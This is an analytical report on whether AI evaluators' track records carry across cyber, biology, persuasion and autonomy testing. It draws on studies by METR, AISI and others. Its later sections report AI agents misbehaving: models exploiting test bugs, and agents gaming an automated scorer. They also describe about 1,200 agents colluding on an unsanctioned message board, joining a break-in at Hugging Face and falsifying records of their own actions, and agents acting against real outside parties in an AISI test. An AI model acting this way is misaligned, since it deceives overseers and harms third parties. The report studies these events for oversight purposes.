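An evaluator can do all of this well and still measure something irrelevant. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, recommends that policymakers ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions. The test may be rigorous, but people often cite it to support claims about AI's ability to reason that go beyond what it measures.

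The Frontier Model Forum describes the same problem in dangerous domains. A test of knowledge about pathogens might measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. Hacking exercises might measure skill at puzzles instead of skill at real attacks, so evaluators can make this error even in their home domain. Careful statistics can make the problem worse, because a narrow confidence interval makes an irrelevant score look authoritative.

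A calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how much the domain-specific steps could matter. Suppose an evaluation is sound only if all seven steps are, and that errors in different steps are independent. If a cyber team new to biology gets each of four steps right 95 per cent of the time and each of the other three 60 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of its evaluations will be sound. Perfecting the four strong steps would increase this to 22 per cent, while raising the three weak ones to 95 per cent would increase it to 70. Real errors are rarely all-or-nothing, but a weak step can easily cancel the benefit of several strong ones.

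Designing a test may be a separate skill from technical work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. These models are excellent programmers. This evidence is only suggestive, because people may have a different mix of strengths.

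### Producing evidence and weighing it

In a LessWrong post about third-party risk assessment, Buck of Redwood Research distinguishes between two kinds of work evaluators do, generating facts and analysing evidence. METR and AISI generate facts when they test models for dangerous abilities, as does Apollo when it tests them for scheming. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR analysed evidence that came mostly from Anthropic.

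Buck suspects that judging a company's overall risk and trying to break into its systems take very different skills, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. In the most dangerous period, Buck expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the relevant facts, with companies reporting the rest. Someone judging the overall risk would then be several steps removed from any particular test, and would gain little from working alongside the people who try to break in. Buck finds it odd that so much writing on the subject, including *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage and colleagues, treats the two as one activity.

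METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but its report still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably catch something worse. That inference is open to dispute, because a model that is good at hiding its misbehaviour would be harder to catch. Running more software tasks would not settle the disagreement.

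But people who have never run a test may not know how tests mislead. An analyst who had never read a transcript might have accepted the figure of 270 hours. The two skills therefore overlap more than Buck suggests, although the post presents the difference only as a plausible guess.

If Buck is even partly right, readers should ask what kind of work a track record covers as well as which domain it comes from. When an evaluator known for measuring cyber abilities reviews a developer's argument about biological risk, it is working in a different domain and also weighing evidence instead of producing it. Its reputation for cyber tests deserves less weight in that review than it would in a biology test that it ran itself.

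### Access and expertise

More access makes many of these steps easier. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. It argues that more of each would help evaluators avoid both missing dangerous abilities and exaggerating them. Time is often short. Apollo and AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

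But an evaluator with access still needs to know what to look for. A team of network engineers could have a model's internal activity, its training records and six months to study it, and still not know which laboratory step most novices fail at. Even experts can struggle to interpret what they find. METR had far more access than most outsiders get when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Yet much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

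In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want AI companies to bring in several evaluators across the main risk areas, "each with deep relevant technical expertise", and to let them publish their disagreements. That would be hard to arrange quickly, because training a specialist such as a virologist takes years, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that people who are good at elicitation and also know a risk domain deeply are scarce.

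## What do cyber, biology, persuasion and autonomy tests each require?

Tests for cyberattack, biological misuse, persuasion and autonomous action differ in what they measure, how directly anyone can check the result, and which specialists they need. Comparing a recent study from each domain gives some idea of how much an evaluator's work changes from one domain to another.

### Cyberattack: a simulated company network

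A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack without human help. AISI spent five months building its hardest one, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing commercially sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and it followed many standard defensive practices. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

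AISI expected the range to stay difficult for a long time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. The results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

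Success in this test is easy to check, because the model either compromised the network or didn't, but failure is harder to interpret. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a bigger budget or different prompts. The successes also all come from one network, so we can't infer from them how often a model would succeed against others. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest only that its true success rate on Zero Energy is at least 74 per cent.

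It is less clear what the result means for a real company, mainly because the network had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders. As an illustration, suppose a security team has a 5 per cent chance each hour of spotting the intruder and shutting it out. A model that needs 15.4 hours would finish 45 per cent of the time, and one that needs 42.6 hours would finish 11 per cent of the time. Two models that both scored 100 per cent without defenders could therefore pose quite different risks.

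AISI also switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the result doesn't show what a criminal could achieve with the public version. Finding that out requires a separate test of how easily people can get around the safeguards.

The last problem was a setup error. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that it gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network, but weak evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. A specialist firm and a national security agency both missed the error, so an evaluator new to the field could easily make a similar one and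 might never notice.

Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is a fair description of their ability, but they could do less damage to a defended company than the result suggests.

Another evaluator's results fell well short of the perfect scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware, where it solved 63 per cent of the challenges labelled easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top tier, called elite. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so even specialists can't reliably judge which problems will be difficult for a model.

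### Biology: novices in a laboratory

Most biological tests consist of questions for the model to answer. One of the most demanding is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Its questions draw on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

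In the format SecureBio recommends, the model must select all the correct statements from a list. With six statements, a random guess has a 1 in 64 chance of being completely right. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. In the 2025 paper that introduced the test, Götting and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent.

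*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that outscores virologists at troubleshooting also makes a novice much more successful in a laboratory. The randomised trial included 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

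The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that doesn't cause disease. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were keeping cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus.

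| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main measure. But only nine people completed all three tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

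The other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of completing a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

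Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biological problems that didn't involve laboratory work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. Results from both kinds of test suggest that AI probably helps novices, but the estimated gains differ in size. The bottom of Zhang's interval is just above the top of the laboratory interval, although accuracy on problems and success at laboratory tasks aren't quite the same quantity.

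Tacit skill, which is hard to put into words, probably explains part of the gap. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. Participants found it so hard at first to use a pipette accurately that the researchers added an easier standard on the second day so people could move on. Novices may also be bad at asking questions. Experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know which detail matters or notice when the answer is wrong. In Zhang's study, the models alone often did better than novices using them.

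The laboratory trial is also out of date, because its participants used models from mid-2025 and current ones are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A question-based test can cover a new model within days, whereas this trial took eight weeks of laboratory work and its results appeared six months after it ended. Epoch AI suggests running such trials at regular intervals, for example every six months, instead of for every model.

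Few AI evaluators could have run this trial alone. It needed a laboratory with suitable biosafety controls, safety training for every participant and approval from an ethics board. Two couriers collected the samples and the researchers shuffled them before testing, so that the assessors would not know who had used AI. Active Site led the trial and supplied most of the researchers, but one of the two senior authors was from METR, an evaluator known for autonomy tests.

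Secrecy makes biological results harder to check. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the trial before authorising publication. Developers often publish much less. Epoch AI describes a trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in which people with ordinary internet access scored 25 per cent and the threshold for significant extra risk was five times that, or 125 per cent. Anthropic didn't explain in its report whether scores could exceed 100 per cent. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed marking scheme could help someone make a weapon, but unclear scoring rules mostly just stop outsiders from judging the test.

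Even the best laboratory trial omits some conditions of a real attack. Participants in this one had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or avoid attention, which could make AI look more useful than it would be to a real attacker. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks and much stronger motivation.

### Persuasion: changing political views

Persuasion tests also need human participants, and far more of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. AISI describes the study as its own, and *Science* published it in December 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them.

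The experiments also had control groups, whose members gave ratings without a persuasive conversation. These groups are essential because ratings also change for other reasons. Someone who first answers 10 will often answer a bit higher the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. A tester who looked only at people who began by disagreeing could mistake this rise for persuasion.

Persuasion tests need many participants because the differences they measure are small. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 9,800 people per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one model shifts ratings by one point more than another. They need fewer if they adjust for people's first ratings. A cyber evaluator used to learning a lot from a dozen runs could badly underestimate how many participants are needed.

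Hackenburg and colleagues found that special training could make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the choice of prompt up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual had much less effect. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims in a conversation, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by about 16 points on average, and about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate. To measure accuracy, the researchers had to check 466,769 claims, so they needed a reliable way to check facts as well as skill in designing surveys.

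When the researchers followed up a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change remained. How quickly the effect fades seems to depend on the belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and that the reduction hadn't faded after two months. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the lasting effect by applying a standard discount to the immediate one.

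Ratings can also change without behaviour changing. If a hundred voters all move from 20 to 30 on a policy, the average rises by 10 points but nobody changes sides. The average rises by the same amount if twenty of them move from 30 to 80 and the rest don't move. Twenty people have then changed sides, though even they may not vote. Outside an experiment, many people would also refuse to discuss politics with a chatbot for several minutes.

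Researchers have begun to measure behaviour directly. Hackenburg, Hewitt, Wagner and Summerfield report in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI's persuasive effect can extend beyond survey answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) adds a comparison with skilled people, which helps to show whether AI brings a new risk or just a cheaper version of an old one. Choosing those people takes judgement, because persuasion has no qualification comparable to a virologist's training, and an expert in spoken debate may be mediocre at persuading strangers by text.

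Persuasion tests also raise an ethical problem that tests on a simulated network don't, because they may mislead the people taking part. Researchers can correct false claims afterwards, but if they correct them immediately, a follow-up a month later measures the effect of the correction as well as the persuasion. If they wait until after the follow-up, people may spend that month believing something false. An ethics committee has to decide which option is acceptable.

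A persuasion test run without participants' consent is more realistic but much less ethical. In 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum to see whether the comments changed users' minds. The forum's moderators made this public, and after the outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results. An evaluator with an excellent record in software tests may never have had to deal with questions of consent.

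### Autonomy: measuring tasks in human hours

METR's main test measures how long a task a model can complete alone, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The model usually takes much less time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

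Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is one half. A curve of this kind can be written as

log-odds of success = b × log₂(h / t)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When t equals h, they are zero, which means even odds. An 80 per cent chance of success corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. If b is 0.6, a task has to be 1.39/0.6, or 2.3, halvings shorter than h for the model to reach that level. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of only two hours.

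The horizon is an average over tasks that vary a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

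METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

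The difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The estimate then depends mostly on an assumption about tasks that nobody has tested. For a model that succeeds at 95 per cent of 16-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of about 480 hours if b is 0.6, but about 154 hours if b is 0.9.

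Adding longer tasks helps, and METR did so in November, but it takes a lot of work. Having three professionals attempt each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Evaluators are therefore tempted to estimate how long people need for a task instead of measuring it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that long tasks are scarcer than short ones and that their human times are more often guesses. Longer tasks would also need replacing soon. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, they would outgrow a set of tasks ten times as long in about a year.

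METR also has to find tasks that a computer can mark. Unlike most work, these are usually self-contained and have a clear definition of success. METR says that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program marks it. Its November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

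A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can do long software tasks, but weaker evidence that it could run a research project or survive unsupervised on the internet. In its report on GPT-5, METR was careful to state that it hadn't assessed the model's alignment or other risks, including misuse, persuasion and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities.

### Which domains are close to each other?

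| | Cyberattack | Biology | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study described above | Model attacks a network | Novices work with and without AI | People rate views after talking to a model | Model attempts tasks timed on people |
| How testers recognise success | The network is compromised | Laboratory measurements, compared with a control group | Survey ratings, compared with a control group | A program marks the task |
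| Scarce expertise | Network security | Virology, biosafety | Survey experiments, fact-checking | Software and AI research |
| Largest gap between test and harm | No defenders | Obtaining materials and making a real pathogen | From ratings to actions | Untidy work with no clear answer |

Cyber and autonomy tests have more in common with each other than either has with persuasion tests. METR's autonomy tasks include cybersecurity tasks, and some of the people it times on its tasks are cybersecurity professionals. AISI, in turn, has borrowed time horizons from autonomy testing and applied them to cyber tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that these cyber time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. METR also uses Inspect, a testing framework that AISI developed. AISI publishes its cyber and autonomy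 research under a single heading, "Cyber & Autonomous Systems", but has separate headings for "Chem-Bio" and "Human Influence".

Biology and persuasion tests require some of the same skills, because the best evidence in both comes from randomised experiments on people. Hong and colleagues cite research on political persuasion as an example of what such trials can reveal. A team that has run persuasion experiments will know how to assign people at random, register its analysis in advance and deal with participants who drop out. For a biology test, it would still need someone else to run the laboratory, and probably to design the tasks.

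How much experience with cyber tests helps with biology depends on the kind of test. An evaluator that runs hacking puzzles can run the VCT on much the same software, because SecureBio has already done the virological work of writing the questions. Running a laboratory trial is a much bigger step, though it would be somewhat easier for a cyber evaluator that has studied how much AI helps novice hackers, because it would already have worked with human participants. The same applies to an autonomy evaluator that has run human trials, as METR did in 2025 with a randomised trial of AI tools with software developers.

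Persuasion tests are very different from both cyber and autonomy tests. No program can mark whether a voter has changed sides, the effects are small and fade, and the participants can be harmed. Experience running an agent for 15 hours on a secure computer is of little use for testing persuasion in a ten-minute conversation.

This ordering supports giving an evaluator's cyber record more weight when judging its autonomy results than its biology or persuasion results, as the earlier statistical model does for neighbouring domains. But similar methods don't prove that the same evaluators do well in both cyber and autonomy, because evaluators may differ mainly in how well they choose tasks.

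### Mistakes that newcomers would probably make

In cyber testing, one success can reasonably count as proof, because a model that breaks into a network once has shown that it can. A cyber evaluator new to biology would probably apply the same standard there. In the laboratory trial, four people with AI and five people without it completed the core tasks. An evaluator without a control group could have announced that AI had enabled four novices to produce a virus.

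Biologists moving into cyber tests would be more likely to dismiss a rare success. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier and easier range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 0 of 10. A standard test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.21, so a researcher used to clinical trials might report no significant difference. But an attacker can often try again, and with a 30 per cent chance of success each time, ten independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

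A persuasion evaluator's likely mistake in biology is to rely on what people say, because its own tests measure people's answers. It might ask novices to describe how they would do a procedure, or whether AI had helped, without ever watching them try. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced. A survey of the first group would have made AI seem more useful than it was.

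Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model specifically to persuade could make it more persuasive than increasing its size would. After such training, one small open model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. An autonomy evaluator that moved into persuasion might still assume that the most capable model is the most dangerous, which is a sensible starting point for long software tasks. If it therefore tested only the newest models in their standard form, it could miss a cheap model that a campaign had adapted to persuade.

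An evaluator can make mistakes even when moving between similar domains. In a cyber range without a planted route, finding an unexpected way in counts as success and is much of what the test measures. In METR's autonomy tasks, a model that exploits a bug in the test has cheated, because the test is meant to measure whether it can do the work. A cyber evaluator that applied its usual scoring rule to those tasks would count cheating as success. Scoring that way produced the highest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

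## What do AI evaluators' records show so far?

Evaluators who change domains may well make mistakes like these. Their records can show this only if someone later found out which of their results were right, and no one has done that for most published evaluations.

### What would count as a check

An evaluator's result can be checked against a later incident, a repeat of the test, a second evaluator's finding, or, if the result was a forecast, what had happened by the forecast date. Repeating a test shows whether it is reliable, but a bad test will give the same wrong answer again. A second evaluator using different tasks provides a better check on validity. An incident is the most convincing check, but somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the model.

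| Domain | Easiest check | What usually stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Another tester repeats the attack | Whether a model that failed would have succeeded with more help |
| Autonomy | Users discover what a released model can do | Judgements about models that companies keep to themselves |
| Alignment | The model misbehaves in real use or in someone else's test | Whether good behaviour in a test was genuine |
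| Biological misuse | A second laboratory trial | Nearly every finding of no serious risk |
| Persuasion | The same experiment with different people | Effects on real votes |

Findings of low risk are the hardest to check, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether or not the evaluator was right. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe within a year is 1 per cent if a verdict of "low risk" is correct and 10 per cent if it is mistaken. A year without a catastrophe is then only 1.1 times as likely if the verdict was correct (0.99/0.90). Someone who starts with even odds that an evaluator gets such verdicts right would need to see 31 of them, each followed by a year without a catastrophe, to become 95 per cent confident.

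### Two government institutes test the same model

In October 2024 the American and British AI Safety Institutes, as both were then called, tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The model is now obsolete, but the exercise is still interesting because two evaluators examined the same model at the same time in four domains: biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards.

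The institutes helped each other with methods and interpretation, but each ran its own tests. To test cyberattack skills, the American institute used Cybench, a public set of exercises, while the British one used both public and privately developed tasks. This makes their scores hard to compare. If each had used 20 tasks and the model had solved about half, the difference in tasks alone could have moved the scores as much as 30 percentage points apart.

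Outsiders can't tell whether the American and British institutes agreed on biology, because the British institute decided not to publish its biological findings. The American institute tested the model on part of LAB-Bench, a public set of nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without software tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from scientific papers. It beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had tools.

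The institutes also tried out their tests on a separate set of tasks, corrected a few bugs in the final set, and warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. These steps improve their process records but don't show whether either institute's conclusions were right. To check that, both would have had to run some of the same tasks or publish their conclusions on the same question.

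### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low, and METR has reviewed all or part of several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each of Anthropic's main claims on whether the company gave enough information and whether its reasoning was sound. It separately states whether METR agrees with the claim. This method allows METR to accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

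METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of that review, but only 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the published version. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime. This meant that METR had helped improve the risk report it was grading, so the final grades are weaker evidence of how good Anthropic's own analysis had been.

In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. But METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it.

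With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but for reasons that its report didn't establish. Someone who scored Anthropic only on its conclusions would have missed this gap in the report.

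METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an updated version that allows for corrections Anthropic was expected to make, and it still concludes that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case. METR also published the original version and recommended that people read that one. In March, METR (2026) had also published two versions of its review of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, with an appendix explaining how they differed. Publishing both versions lets readers see which problems Anthropic fixed only after an outsider pointed them out.

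### Doubts about the evaluator's own methods

METR's most candid review so far appeared in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing and METR's conclusions didn't change.

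Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

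That last admission greatly reduces what readers can learn from the verdict. Suppose METR would conclude "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk was low and 80 per cent of the time when it was high. A reader who was 80 per cent confident that the risk was low should be only 83 per cent confident after learning that METR agreed. METR deserves credit for disclosing the problem, but disclosing it doesn't make the methods more sensitive.

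METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related disagreement between METR and Anthropic over how Anthropic reported the speed-up that AI gave its research. Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as significant but smaller than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

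The two organisations were looking at the same figures, so their disagreement was about how to describe an uncertain number. We can't tell from METR's calculation whether Anthropic's data were right, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from repeating much of the analysis. In its separate assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table is useful because it shows how much evidence is missing, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence.

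The reviews of October 2025 and of May, October and November 2026 all ended in agreement that the risk was low or very low. Even if a year without incident follows each review, the earlier calculation would raise the probability that METR gets such verdicts right from 50 per cent to only 59 per cent. The true increase should be smaller because the last two reviews cover the same generation of models.

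### Where METR draws the line

METR usually makes clear how far its conclusions extend. When it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had an agreement with Anthropic that covered only the model's ability to do AI research and development. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

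The 2025 sabotage review similarly noted that Anthropic's report didn't cover other harms, such as helping novices make biological weapons. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have dealt with sabotage, misalignment and automated research, so they don't require readers to trust METR's judgment on virology.

In an earlier evaluation, conducted in June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests before, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged, in something close to a forecast, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks "fully and reliably".

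Later experience with the model could contradict this claim, so it is easier to check than a general verdict of low risk. But the wording is so loose that METR would still be right if Mythos 5 turned out to complete half of such projects. Few people have much reason to check, since METR published its evaluation of the model's successor 12 weeks later. Such checks may also become rarer because, as Kinniment and colleagues warn, these abilities are getting harder to measure.

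METR's most easily confirmed findings are probably the weaknesses it has found in companies' monitoring systems, because a company that doubts one can try the attack itself. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system and discovered new vulnerabilities. METR had also discovered new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system in the spring. These results suggest that METR's skill carries over from one company to another, but both were in the same domain.

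### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face required yet another kind of work, reconstructing something that had already happened. The subject was familiar, because that spring METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had assessed the risks from AI agents inside four developers, including OpenAI.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were taking a cybersecurity test in which some tasks were accidentally impossible, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

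OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data, and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. On the third visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after two days, the mistake would probably have ended up in the published report, which shows that a correction can reflect an evaluator's access more than its competence.

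The investigation mainly covered the week from 7 to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's separate report drew partly on METR's work, but METR didn't see it before publication or try to confirm its claims. Readers therefore can't treat the two accounts of the attack as independent checks.

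METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also disclosed that its investigators knew a damaging report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. The investigators stand by their conclusions. Few auditors would admit this kind of pressure, but readers still can't tell which passages would have been harsher without it.

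The investigation is also a rare check on one of METR's earlier judgements. In June, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. Less than two weeks later, agents in an experiment that used GPT-5.6 Sol and other models set up the message board. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

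The attack counts against METR's June inference, but it is hard to say how much. Some of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and the attack doesn't contradict METR's main conclusion that month, that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. People could reasonably disagree about whether to record a miss for METR.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators admits to not expecting the attack. A specialist's surprise is evidence that specialists had underestimated the danger. If the investigators had published probabilities for this kind of event beforehand, readers could have scored their forecasts.

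### The British institute's July incident

On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

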